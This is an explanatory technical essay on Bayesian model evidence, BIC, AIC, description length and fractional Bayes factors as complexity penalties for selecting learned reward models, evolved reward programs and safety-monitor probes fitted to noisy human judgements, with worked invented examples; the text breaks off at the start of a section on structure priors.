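# Bayesian model evidence as a complexity penalty for learned reward models and monitors

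## Reward programs, monitors and the risk of overfitting

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train the system, called the policy, or to pick the best of several of its outputs. A monitor is a learned function that flags an AI system's outputs or actions as bad. Developers fit both to the judgements of human raters, which are noisy because raters disagree with one another, misread answers and get tired. A function that is flexible enough will fit this noise as well as the judgements the raters share.

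Bayesian model evidence, or marginal likelihood, is a score for comparing models that differ in flexibility. It is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over its possible parameter values, with each value weighted by how plausible it was before the data were seen. The score falls when a model has more flexibility than it needs to explain the data. This penalty matters more now that language models write dozens of reward functions, since some will by luck match the judgements they are compared with.

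### Comparisons and labels

Reward models are often trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same task, such as two answers to one question, and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to many such choices and then trains the policy to score well on it. AI judges can replace the raters with comparable results, according to *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that comparisons are usually easier to collect than accurate scores. However, comparisons give only an order, which the reward model has to turn back into a number. Comparisons also remove some noise. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two videos instead of grading each one, to reduce the effect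 of individual bias.

Monitors usually learn from labels on single items. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Each is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a larger model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes check users' requests rather than the model's replies, but a monitor of outputs would also need texts labelled harmful or benign. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and a set of "hard negatives", harmless questions that look like attacks. The team fitted each probe by minimising cross-entropy, which amounts to maximising the likelihood, the probability that a probe with fixed parameter values gives to the data. Even with expert labellers, Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account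 for some of the probes' apparent mistakes.

### Structure and parameters

A candidate is one of the reward programs, reward models or monitors being compared, and it has a structure and a set of parameters. These are easiest to tell apart in a reward program, which is a reward function written in ordinary source code. In *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026), the structure is the program's stages, reward terms and completion conditions, and the parameters are the numbers they use, such as weights, tolerances and thresholds.

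*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example of a reward program for a robot hand turning an object to a target orientation. The program adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a distance term and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spin. Raising a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30 changes a parameter. Replacing the raw distance with a decaying exponential changes the structure, as does adding the spin penalty, which applies only above an angular speed of 0.5. The finished program has seven such constants. In the printed code, the spin penalty is largest just above the threshold and fades as the object spins faster, a quirk that a reader could easily miss.

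In a neural reward model or a probe the architecture is the structure and the trained weights are the parameters.

### Searching over programs

Evolutionary search proposes a batch of candidates, fits their parameters, scores each one and varies the best to make the next batch. Genetic programming applies this cycle to programs, using mutation to alter one part of a program and crossover to join parts of two parents. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) traces its use for rewards to Niekum and colleagues (2010), who mutated reward expressions directly. Classical versions make changes at random and so scale badly. A language model can instead read the task description and propose an edit that has some chance of helping.

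Eureka was an early and influential system of this kind. GPT-4 reads the source code of a simulated environment and writes 16 reward programs, including their constants. Eureka trains a policy on each program and scores the policy on the task's own metric, such as whether the robot succeeded. It then adds the best program and a summary of how training went to the prompt, and runs this cycle for five rounds. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

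REvolve keeps a population of reward programs instead of a single best one and uses GPT-4 for both mutation and crossover. Human evaluators watch pairs of 30 to 40 second clips showing policies trained on different reward programs and choose the one they prefer. An Elo system, the method used to rank chess players, converts these choices into a fitness score. Hazra and colleagues engaged ten evaluators per generation, each of whom judged 20 pairs, giving 200 judgements for a generation of 16 new programs. The evaluators judge the trained policy's behaviour, and REvolve does not test whether the program's own scores would have predicted their choices.

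*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unfamiliar reward terms, the Guardian makes cautious repairs, and the Evolver recombines good programs. All three draw on a pool of the five best programs so far. Like Eureka, R2E scores each candidate by the task performance of a policy trained with it.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs reward programs for robots that move through crowds, and it trains no policies in the early generations of its search. It orders stored trajectories by fixed rules that put success above progress and progress above collision, then scores each reward program by the rank correlation between that order and the program's own. It scores programs with small, briefly trained policies in the middle of the search and with full policies at the end.

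The evidence requires scoring a reward program by the likelihood it gives to human judgements, and none of these four systems does this. EvoNav's first stage is the closest in form. It would be a search over programs that predict people's choices if raters supplied the ordering instead of the rules, and a probability replaced the correlation.

Such a search would take little computation. Li and colleagues estimate that a single evaluation by policy training takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours, whereas EvoNav's first stage takes minutes of processor time per generation. Faster scoring lets a search try many more programs against the same data, which increases the risk of overfitting.

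### Fitting noise

A candidate overfits when it matches chance patterns in the data used to fit or choose it, so that it does worse on new cases than its score suggests. Fitting can cause this within a single program, when a weight takes a value that suits a few odd judgements. Choosing among many programs can also cause it, even if none of them were fitted, because the top score is partly due to luck.

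*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the second effect. In it, a language model evolved programs that rank hotels, using data on clicks and bookings. At first the model could rewrite only the training objective. Scores rose steadily on the data used for selection, but on 60,000 held-out queries the best evolved objective beat its starting point by 0.0002 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most components of the evolved programs had true effects below 0.005, while the selection score had an error of 0.007 to 0.009 in either direction. When the same loop could rewrite the whole pipeline, including features and models, about 70% of the gains survived because the available improvements were larger relative to the noise.

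Kramár and colleagues met the same problem with monitors. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best achievable probe. But the gains on test data were smaller than the gains in search scores, and the team attributes a large early improvement to "climbing randomness". The team also deliberately used test sets that differed from the selection data, so luck may not explain the whole shortfall.

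Repeating runs can reduce some noise. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved code-writing pipelines, reports that scores fell by 5–7% when averages of five runs replaced single runs. Xu and colleagues build repetition into InterEvolve. After a numerical optimiser tunes the constants of each structure, InterEvolve runs the strongest candidate and the current best three more times each. The candidate replaces the current best only if its lead exceeds the variation between runs. This works because a simulator supplies new trials on demand. A stored human judgement stays the same however often a program is scored against it, so repetition can't correct a mistaken one, and gathering new evidence takes more hours from raters.

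Programs found by search can also bloat, growing in size without becoming more accurate. Patel and Patel removed the components of their best evolved objective one at a time and found that one of them, a blending weight that adjusted itself to each query, made results worse. Fixing it to a constant improved all three of their measures. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which studies programs that speed up computer systems, reports that longer programs are not inherently more effective and advises filtering out overly long ones. Late changes to a program can be unnecessary even when scores rise. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that, on mathematical benchmarks, tuning the constants of one intermediate program often matched or beat the final result of the whole run.

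A large program is not necessarily overfit. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) found that evolved programs could use many input features and still generalise well, contrary to classical theory. The paper conjectures that the language model's prior knowledge and selection among discrete programs may together limit overfitting. Even if that explanation is wrong, the result counts against penalising programs for length alone.

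### The price of a held-out set

The usual defence against overfitting is to hold out some data, fit the candidates on the rest and compare them on the held-out part. With few labels, this leaves less data for fitting and makes the comparison imprecise. Suppose a team has 200 comparisons and holds out 50. If a program agrees with the raters 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured agreement is about 6.5 percentage points, larger than many differences worth detecting. Halving that error takes four times as many held-out judgements. When Patel and Patel enlarged their scoring set from 1,600 to 6,000 queries, the noise halved, consistent with this rate, and the gain that survived on new data tripled. They had hundreds of thousands of queries to draw on, which a team that pays raters by the hour does not have.

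The held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time a search uses it to decide which program survives, the choice depends partly on chance features of the set. If 80 equally good programs, the number that one run of Eureka or R2E generates, were scored on those 50 comparisons and their errors were independent, the luckiest would look about 16 points better than it is. Programs from one search resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it grows with every further round. An unbiased estimate for the winner therefore requires another set that played no part in the search.

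### Three invented reward programs

In an invented example, raters have compared 200 pairs of answers from a language model, as many judgements as REvolve's evaluators made in one generation. Program A has one weight and scores an answer only on its correctness. Program B adds a weight on the answer's length. Program C has six weights, including those two, and conditional terms that apply only to some answers.

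Each program scores both answers in a pair, and a wider gap between the scores means a higher probability that the rater preferred the higher-scoring answer. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all 200 pairs, of the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the rater's choice, and closer to zero is better. A program that guesses gives every choice a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is 200 × ln(1/2), or −138.6. The last column below converts each total into a typical (geometric mean) probability per choice.

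| Program | Weights | Log-likelihood at the best-fitting weights | Typical probability per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | −138.6 | 0.50 |
| A: correctness | 1 | −112.0 | 0.57 |
| B: correctness and length | 2 | −106.5 | 0.59 |
| C: six weights, conditional terms | 6 | −101.9 | 0.60 |

These scores are in nats, and a lead of 1 nat means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the higher-scoring program. B leads A by 5.5 nats, a factor of about 245. C leads B by 4.6 nats, a factor of about 100, so C ranks first on log-likelihood alone.

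Part of that lead would appear even if C's extra terms were worthless. In large samples, a weight unrelated to the judgements still raises the best-fitting log-likelihood by half a nat on average, because it can fit noise. B's one extra weight raised it by eleven times that amount. C's four extra weights raised it by 4.6 nats, where noise alone would give 2 on average. If the conditions in C's code were fixed in advance, four useless weights would do at least that well about once in 18 tries. Among 80 such programs, four or five would be expected to reach that lead by chance. The log-likelihood can't be used to identify them, because adding a term to a program and refitting never lowers it.

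## How the evidence penalises complexity

In place of the likelihood at the best-fitting weights, the evidence uses an average over all possible weights. For a candidate M with parameters w and data D, it is

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

The first factor inside the integral is the likelihood. The second is the parameter prior, the probability distribution a developer gives the parameters before seeing the data. In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2001) describe the value of the integral as the probability of generating the observed data with parameter values picked at random from the prior.

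*Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992), which introduced many neural-network researchers to this method, separates two levels of inference. The first level fits the parameters of one model. Here the evidence is only the constant that makes the probabilities of the parameter values sum to one, and most people ignore it. The second level compares models. A model's probability given the data is proportional to its evidence times its structure prior, the probability it had before the data arrived. If two models were equally probable beforehand, the ratio of their evidences, called the Bayes factor, gives the odds between them. MacKay treats the parameter prior as part of the model, so one program with two different parameter priors counts as two models.

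### Spreading probability over possible data

Suppose a rater chooses between a longer and a shorter answer in each of four pairs. The rater's choices can form 16 sequences. One candidate model ignores length and gives every sequence a probability of 1/16. The other has a single parameter, the probability that the rater picks the longer answer, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

| Times the rater picked the longer answer | Number of sequences | Ignoring length: evidence | One parameter: likelihood at its best-fitting value | One parameter: evidence |
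|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.033 |

Each probability in the table is for one particular sequence of choices. At its best-fitting value, the one-parameter candidate always fits at least as well as the candidate that ignores length, but its evidence is higher only when all four choices go the same way. When the rater picks the longer answer three times out of four, the best-fitting likelihood favours the extra parameter, while the evidence slightly favours the candidate without it.

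This happens because a candidate's evidence must sum to one over all 16 sequences, so the extra probability on one-sided sequences has to come from the mixed ones. The best-fitting likelihoods don't have to sum to one. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example with data that form a straight line. A model with only a slope and a polynomial with 100 terms can both fit the line perfectly. But random draws from the polynomial's prior are almost always curves, so the polynomial gives the line far less probability.

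A candidate can also be too simple. The one that ignores length loses by a factor of 3.2 when the rater picks the longer answer all four times. MacKay proves that if one of the candidates produced the data, with parameters drawn from its prior, its log evidence is on average higher than that of any other fixed candidate. The penalty therefore does not systematically favour candidates that are too simple or too complex, although a particular data set can still favour the wrong one.

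### The Occam factor

With more data the likelihood forms a narrow peak, and the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width. For a candidate with one parameter and a uniform prior, MacKay writes this as

evidence ≈ best-fitting likelihood × (posterior width ÷ prior width)

The posterior is the distribution over the parameter given the data. The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's, and it is below one whenever the data have narrowed the range of plausible values.

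If the rater picks the longer answer in 150 of 200 pairs, the posterior width is about 0.077, counting the width of a bell curve as 2.5 standard deviations. The prior width is 1, so the evidence is about 7.7% of the likelihood at the best-fitting rate, a penalty of 2.57 nats. MacKay suggests thinking of the candidate as a set of equivalent submodels, only one of which remains plausible given the data. Here there are about 13, each covering a different range of rates, and the candidate's prior probability is divided among them.

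With several parameters, the Occam factor is the ratio of posterior volume to prior volume, so the penalties for individual parameters multiply. A parameter that needs fine tuning incurs a large penalty because the data rule out nearly all of its prior range, while one that the data don't constrain incurs none, since its posterior is as wide as its prior. MacKay also stresses that the factor does not depend on how much computation a model needs, so a reward program that takes a second to score each answer is not penalised for being slower than one that takes a millisecond.

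### Predicting one judgement at a time

The evidence is also a product of predictions. The rules of probability allow its logarithm to be written as a sum over the judgements y₁ to yₙ:

ln p(D | M) = ln p(y₁ | M) + ln p(y₂ | y₁, M) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

The candidate predicts the first judgement from its prior alone, updates its parameters, predicts the second, and so on. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces the use of this form to at least 1984, in work by the statistician Philip Dawid.

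In the four-comparison example, suppose the rater picks the longer answer three times and then the shorter one. The one-parameter candidate gives these choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5, which multiply to 1/20, the 0.05 in the table. If the rater had picked the shorter answer first, the probabilities would have been 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, which also multiply to 1/20. The product is the same for any order of the choices. Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log predictive probability is the only score whose total over successive predictions does not depend on the order of the data.

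Every judgement thus serves once as test data before it serves as training data, so the evidence needs no held-out set. In the words of *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, "the future is never used to predict the past". Fong and Holmes show that the log evidence exactly equals the number of judgements times the average cross-validation score, where the average covers every size of held-out set and every way of choosing one. Holding out 50 of 200 judgements gives just one of these splits.

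In this form, the penalty comes from errors the candidate makes while it is still learning its parameters. Suppose the longer answer wins 15 of the first 20 of the 200 comparisons. The one-parameter candidate scores 2.57 nats lower over the whole set than a candidate with the rate fixed at 75% from the start, and 1.45 nats of that loss come from the first 20 comparisons. A candidate with six parameters makes more of these early errors because it has more to learn.

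Whether early errors should count is debatable. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms in the sum come from predictions based, on average, on less than 5% of the data. With 200 comparisons, those are the first 20 predictions, based on fewer than ten comparisons on average. They depend heavily on the prior, and a developer who will deploy only the finished reward model may not care about them. Fong and Holmes suggest starting to score after a preparatory phase, though the result then depends partly on the order of the comparisons.

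### From the integral to BIC

The integral rarely has an exact solution. The Laplace approximation replaces the peak with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. Let g(w) be the logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, and let ŵ be the parameter values at which it peaks. The slope of g is zero there, so its expansion around the peak starts with a quadratic term:

g(w) ≈ g(ŵ) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ)

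The matrix A holds the second derivatives of g with their signs reversed, and it measures how sharply g falls away in each direction. The exponential of this quadratic is a Gaussian, whose integral over k parameters has a known value. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | ŵ, M) + ln p(ŵ | M) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det A

The last three terms together are the log of the Occam factor. The approximation drops the cubic and higher terms of the expansion and ignores any other peaks. If some peaks are copies of one another because swapping two parameters leaves every prediction unchanged, MacKay multiplies the result by the number of copies. Lauritzen's *Bayesian Model Comparison* gives a relative error of order 1/n, where n is the number of observations. In the example with a single rate, the approximation is about 14% too high for three choices out of four and 0.3% too high for 150 out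 of 200. The approximation needs only the fitted parameters and A, which a developer would compute anyway to put error bars on the weights, although A becomes unmanageably large for a neural network.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies this further by keeping only what grows with n. Each judgement adds roughly the same curvature, so A is close to n times J, the average curvature per judgement. This ignores the curvature of the prior. The determinant of nJ is nᵏ times the determinant of J, so the last term of the approximation becomes −(k/2) ln n − ½ ln det J. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, keeps the first part and drops the second, together with the prior density and the 2π term:

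ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | ŵ, M) − (k/2) ln n

In large samples the prior hardly moves the posterior's peak, so ŵ can be the best-fitting values. Many texts multiply the formula by −2, which reverses the sign but doesn't change how models rank. Each parameter lowers the log evidence by half the log of the sample size, because the posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n. With 200 comparisons, it narrows by a factor of about 14, which lowers the log evidence by 2.65 nats per parameter.

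Schwarz proves that the dropped terms stay bounded as n grows, but they don't shrink, so BIC can be wrong by the same amount at any sample size. In the example with 150 choices out of 200, the error is only 0.08 nats because the uniform prior happens to work well with BIC. Lecture notes from CBMS (2012) report the statistician Adrian Raftery's observation that the dropped terms cancel exactly when the prior is a bell curve centred on the best-fitting values and carries as much information as one observation. No one could have chosen that centre before seeing the data, so BIC's implicit prior makes the evidence for every candidate slightly too high.

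BIC also assumes that the data can determine every parameter. Suppose a search fitted the length threshold in one of C's conditional terms as well as the term's weight. If the true weight were zero, the threshold would affect no score and no amount of data could determine it. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, find that for such models BIC's penalty generally doesn't match the large-sample behaviour of the evidence and is usually too high.

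### AIC and BIC on the three programs

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) looks similar to BIC, but Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, explain it as an estimate of how well the fitted model would predict new data. In log-likelihood units, it subtracts one nat per parameter, whatever the sample size. Half of that nat removes the gain a parameter makes by fitting noise, and the other half covers the loss on new data that occurs because fitting noise makes the parameter's estimate slightly wrong. The correction holds only on average, and Gelman and colleagues warn that it is too large when an informative prior has already limited overfitting.

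The two criteria disagree about the three invented reward programs, which had 200 comparisons to explain.

| Program | Weights | Log-likelihood | AIC (log-likelihood units) | BIC (log-likelihood units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correctness | 1 | −112.0 | −113.0 | −114.7 |
| B: correctness and length | 2 | −106.5 | −108.5 | −111.8 |
| C: six weights, conditional terms | 6 | −101.9 | −107.9 | −117.8 |

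C still ranks first under AIC, though its lead over B shrinks from 4.6 nats to 0.6. BIC ranks B first, about 2.9 nats ahead of A (a factor of 17) and 6.0 nats ahead of C (a factor of 400). If the three programs were equally plausible beforehand and BIC were exact, the probabilities would be about 94% for B, 5% for A and 0.2% for C.

A program with useless extra weights is much more likely to win by luck under AIC than under BIC. For C to overtake B, its four extra weights must raise the log-likelihood by more than 4 nats under AIC and by more than 10.6 under BIC. Four useless weights would gain more than 4 nats about once in 11 tries and more than 10.6 about once in 3,500. Among 80 programs with four useless extra weights each, about seven on average would beat B under AIC, and probably none would under BIC. More data does not make these lucky wins rarer under AIC, because its threshold stays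 at 4 nats however many comparisons the raters supply.

BIC can reject real terms until there is enough data. Suppose 2 of C's 4.6 nats come from noise and the other 2.6 reflect something true about the raters. With 1,000 comparisons, the true part would grow to about 13 nats, for a total of 15, while BIC's penalty for the four weights would rise only to 13.8, so C would overtake B. MacKay describes the same pattern in general terms, with the penalty for a bad fit growing in proportion to the amount of data and the Occam factor's penalty growing only with its logarithm.

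Schwarz observes that BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC when there are at least eight observations. He argues that AIC cannot be the best rule in large samples if his assumptions hold, including that one of the candidate models is true and that the aim is to identify it. Gelman and colleagues instead want to measure how well models predict. They leave BIC out of their comparison because it was not designed for that, and they note that a complicated model can predict well and still have a poor BIC.

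In large samples AIC approaches leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each of the 200 judgements from the other 199 and so assesses a candidate that has almost finished learning. The evidence, which BIC approximates, can be computed by predicting each judgement from only the earlier ones, so it also counts the errors the candidate makes while learning. A team that wants the most accurate reward model from its 200 judgements has some reason to prefer AIC, but one choosing among hundreds of evolved programs has more reason to prefer BIC, because it protects against terms that fit the judgements by chance.

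### Large models with tight priors

AIC and BIC both count parameters, but the evidence has no term for their number and depends instead on the functions that the prior generates. Rasmussen and Ghahramani demonstrate this by fitting sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. Each increase in the model's order adds waves of higher frequency, each with its own weight. When the prior gave weights the same typical size at every frequency, the evidence peaked at around order 6, which has 13 weights, and fell for larger models. When the prior made weights typically smaller at higher frequencies, the evidence stayed flat once the model was large enough, and adding more waves hardly changed the predictions.

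The penalty now applied to the roughness of the functions instead of the number of waves. Rasmussen and Ghahramani fixed the order at 200, which means 401 weights for 24 points, and varied how quickly the expected size of the weights shrank with frequency. The evidence peaked at an intermediate rate, because slower shrinkage made the functions too rough for the data and faster shrinkage made them too smooth.

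MacKay found the same in an earlier comparison on 37 noisy points. The best polynomial had 38 coefficients and a log evidence of −47, and a neural network with 25 parameters had −12.6. Splines with more than 80 coefficients, under a prior that favoured smooth curves, had the highest log evidence, at −5.6. On a second data set, which MacKay generated from a function with three coefficients, a three-coefficient model of the right type had the highest log evidence by about 15 nats. The evidence therefore favoured a model with more parameters than data points in one case and a very small model in the other.

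The same calculation can reverse the verdict on program C. Assume that the log-likelihood is quadratic near its peak and that the prior for each of C's four extra weights is a bell curve centred on zero. Let r be the information that the 200 comparisons carry about a weight, divided by the information in its prior. C's lead over B in log evidence is then

4.6 × r/(1 + r) − 4 × ½ ln(1 + r)

The first term is the improvement in fit, reduced because the prior shrinks the weights. The second is the penalty for the four weights. If the prior carries as much information as one comparison, r is 200 and C trails by 6.0 nats, the same as under BIC. If it carries as much information as all 200 comparisons, r is 1 and C leads by 0.9 nats. The program still has six weights, but its conditional terms can now make only small adjustments to the scores. A developer would need a reason, before looking at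 the data, to expect small adjustments, because choosing r to make C win would reintroduce the overfitting.

### Evidence as a code length

An efficient code uses short messages for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome with probability p is −ln p nats. The negative log evidence is therefore the length of the shortest message that transmits the data using the candidate, so choosing the highest evidence means choosing the shortest message. Guessing takes 200 bits for 200 choices, one for each. The BIC values give estimates of about 161 bits for B, 165 for A and 170 for C.

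In *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond (2025) builds such a message by encoding the form of the function, then its parameters, and then the data's departures from the function's predictions. Giving a parameter to many decimal places lengthens the message, but rounding it too coarsely makes the departures larger. The best rounding step is √(12/I), where I is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak.

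For the rater who picked the longer answer in 150 of 200 pairs, the best step is about 0.11. The rate of 0.75 is about seven steps from zero, which takes 1.96 nats to state, and rounding adds half a nat on average. The total of 2.46 nats is close to the 2.57 from the integral. Because the curvature grows in proportion to the data, the best step shrinks as 1/√n, so the code length for each parameter grows as half of ln n, the same penalty as in BIC. Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, distinguish "stiff" parameters, which need precise values and so a long code, from "sloppy" ones, which can vary with little effect on the predictions and add almost nothing to the code length.

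Desmond shows that this description length is effectively the Laplace approximation to the evidence combined with a particular structure prior. MacKay noted the connection in 1992 but saw no advantage in working with code lengths and recommended approximating the evidence directly. Code lengths do have one practical use for evolved programs, because they explicitly include the length needed to state the program. Kronberger and colleagues point out that a search can insert another function or input variable into an expression without adding a fitted parameter. The longer expression then gets a better BIC score for any improvement in fit, however small. The Occam factor does little to prevent this because it covers only the parameters, so the penalty for the longer program has to come from the structure prior.

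## Priors on parameters and on program structure

The Occam factor is the ratio of a parameter's posterior width to its prior width. The posterior width comes mostly from the data, but the developer chooses the prior width and so controls the size of the penalty. That choice can determine whether program B has higher evidence than program A.

### The width of the parameter prior

B's length weight has a best-fitting value of 0.66 and a posterior width of 0.2 when length is in hundreds of words. Widths here are standard deviations, and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. A and B share the correctness weight and give it the same prior, so its penalty nearly cancels. The formula that compared C with B, applied to one extra weight, gives B's lead over A in log evidence as

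5.5 × r/(1 + r) − ½ ln(1 + r)

where r is the square of the prior width divided by the posterior width.

| Prior width | B's lead over A (nats) | Estimated length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| 100 | −0.7 | 0.66 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 100 reverses the ranking, even though the estimated weight stays the same to two decimal places. A developer who inspects only the fitted programs would not notice the reversal. *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) notes that, in searches for formulas that fit data, changing the bounds of a uniform prior can likewise reorder the formulas without changing the posterior over any formula's parameters.

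A change of units can cause the reversal by accident. If a developer switches from hundreds of words to single words, the best-fitting weight becomes 0.0066 and its posterior width becomes 0.002. A prior width of 1, left unchanged in the code, then equals a width of 100 in the old units, so the comparison favors A.

A very wide prior is a strong assumption about the raters, even though it may look neutral. Suppose the gap between two scores is the log of the odds that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. A length weight of 5 then means odds of 148 to 1 in favour of an answer that is 100 words longer and equally correct, and a weight of -5 means the same odds against it. A prior of width 100 gives a 96% probability to weights more extreme than these. B loses under this prior because most of its probability goes to raters who care about almost nothing except length.

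In *Bayes Factors* (1995), Kass and Raftery advise checking how much a conclusion depends on the prior. B leads A for every prior width below about 49, so a developer can defend B without choosing an exact width. The case for C depends more on the prior, because C beats B only if the prior on its four extra weights is less than about 2.5 times as wide as their posterior.

A developer could also choose the prior width that gives the highest evidence. With a single extra weight, this removes the protection against overfitting. B becomes A as the width shrinks to zero, so B at its best width can never have lower evidence than A. Bartlett and colleagues describe a milder version by Werner and colleagues (2022), in which all parameters share one width. This limits the freedom to fit, but Bartlett and colleagues question whether a prior centred on zero with a common width suits every formula.

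### Improper priors

A developer who doesn't trust any particular width might want a flat prior over all real numbers. Such a prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, writes the density of an improper prior as a function multiplied by an unspecified constant c. For a flat prior, the function equals 1 everywhere. The constant doesn't affect the posterior when a developer fits a single program, because it cancels from the numerator and denominator.

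Only B has a length weight, so the constant c from that weight's flat prior does not cancel in the Bayes factor between A and B. The Bayes factor is about 123c in B's favour, and nothing determines c. Limiting the prior to a finite range sets c to one divided by the width of the range. A width of 10 gives odds of 12 to 1 for B, and a width of 1,000 gives 8 to 1 for A. As the width grows without limit, the evidence for B falls to zero and the Bayes factor favours A whatever the raters chose. A flat prior on the correctness weight would not cause this problem, because the same constant would appear in the evidence for both programs and cancel.

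Strachan and van Dijk (2014), in *Divergent Priors and Well Behaved Bayes Factors*, show that some improper priors do give well-defined Bayes factors, but they warn against using them straightforwardly. Spiegelhalter and Smith (1982) tried to determine the constant by imagining the smallest experiment that could compare the models and setting its Bayes factor to 1. O'Hagan tests this on a regression with one coefficient and finds that the answer depends on the input value chosen for the imagined experiment. The model with the coefficient is certain to win if that value is very large and certain to lose if it is very small.

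Banning improper priors would remove the undefined constant, but O'Hagan argues that Bayes factors are also sensitive to mistakes in proper priors. The table for program B shows this sensitivity.

### The fractional Bayes factor

Another remedy is to use part of the data to form the prior. A developer could start with flat priors, fit the weights to 14 of the 200 comparisons, and use the resulting posterior as the prior for the other 186. The constant cancels in the first step. But the result depends on which 14 comparisons the developer picks, and there are about 10²¹ ways to pick them. Statisticians have proposed averaging over many such choices, though O'Hagan points out that the kind of average to use is not obvious.

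O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids the choice by using a small fraction of the information in every comparison. If a training sample contains m of the n comparisons, its likelihood is roughly the likelihood of the whole data set raised to the power b = m/n. Writing L(w) for the full likelihood and p(w) for the prior, each program gets the score

q = ∫ L(w) p(w) dw ÷ ∫ L(w)ᵇ p(w) dw

The fractional Bayes factor is the ratio of two programs' scores. The unspecified constant appears in both integrals of each score and cancels.

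With a flat prior and a bell-shaped likelihood, the top integral is the peak of the likelihood, L̂, times the volume under a curve of height one. Raising the likelihood to the power b changes the peak to L̂ᵇ and widens the curve by a factor of 1/√b for each of the program's k weights. The volumes cancel except for this widening, which leaves

ln q ≈ (1 − b) ln L̂ + (k/2) ln b

Bartlett and colleagues report that O'Hagan suggests a fraction of either (ln n)/n or 1/√n and finds the latter more robust. For 200 comparisons, 1/√n is 0.071, or about 14 comparisons' worth of information. With this fraction, B retains 92.9% of its 5.5-nat advantage in fit, or 5.1 nats. Subtracting the 1.3-nat penalty for its extra weight leaves B about 3.8 nats ahead of A. With the smaller fraction, (ln n)/n, B leads by 3.5 nats, so the choice of fraction matters much less here than the choice between prior widths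 of 1 and 100.

The result favours B more than any Gaussian prior centred on zero could. Such a prior gives B a lead of at most 3.8 nats, at a width of about 0.6. The fractional Bayes factor replaces the developer's prior with one only 3.8 times as wide as the posterior and already centred on the best-fitting weight. This makes the penalty per weight half as large as in BIC.

The lighter penalty also helps C, which now trails B by 1.0 nat instead of 6.0 under BIC. Adding four useless weights to B would improve its score by chance about once in 45 tries, compared with once in 3,500 under BIC. Kronberger and colleagues use a version for symbolic regression that subtracts a further 0.87 nats per parameter. The constant comes from the code-length approach, where Bartlett and colleagues interpret it as part of the prior on a formula's structure. With this extra penalty, B leads A by 2.9 nats and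 C by 4.5, and the four useless weights would improve the score by chance once in 1,200 tries.

The formula has no term for the curvature of the likelihood, so a weight that needs fine tuning gets the same penalty as one that could take almost any value. Bartlett and colleagues consider this a possible drawback. The choice of a flat starting prior could also affect the result. *Sensitivity of the Fractional Bayes Factor to Prior Distributions* (Conigliani and O'Hagan, 2000) says that this effect is easy to check for proper priors, but that most methods of checking it give trivial answers for improper ones.

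### A price for each symbol

Like BIC, the fractional Bayes factor doesn't penalize a program's form. A search could try hundreds of one-weight variants of program A, such as ones that use the square root or logarithm of correctness, until one happened to fit the raters' noise. A structure prior can correct for this by subtracting the negative log of the form's prior probability, a penalty in nats, from the log evidence.

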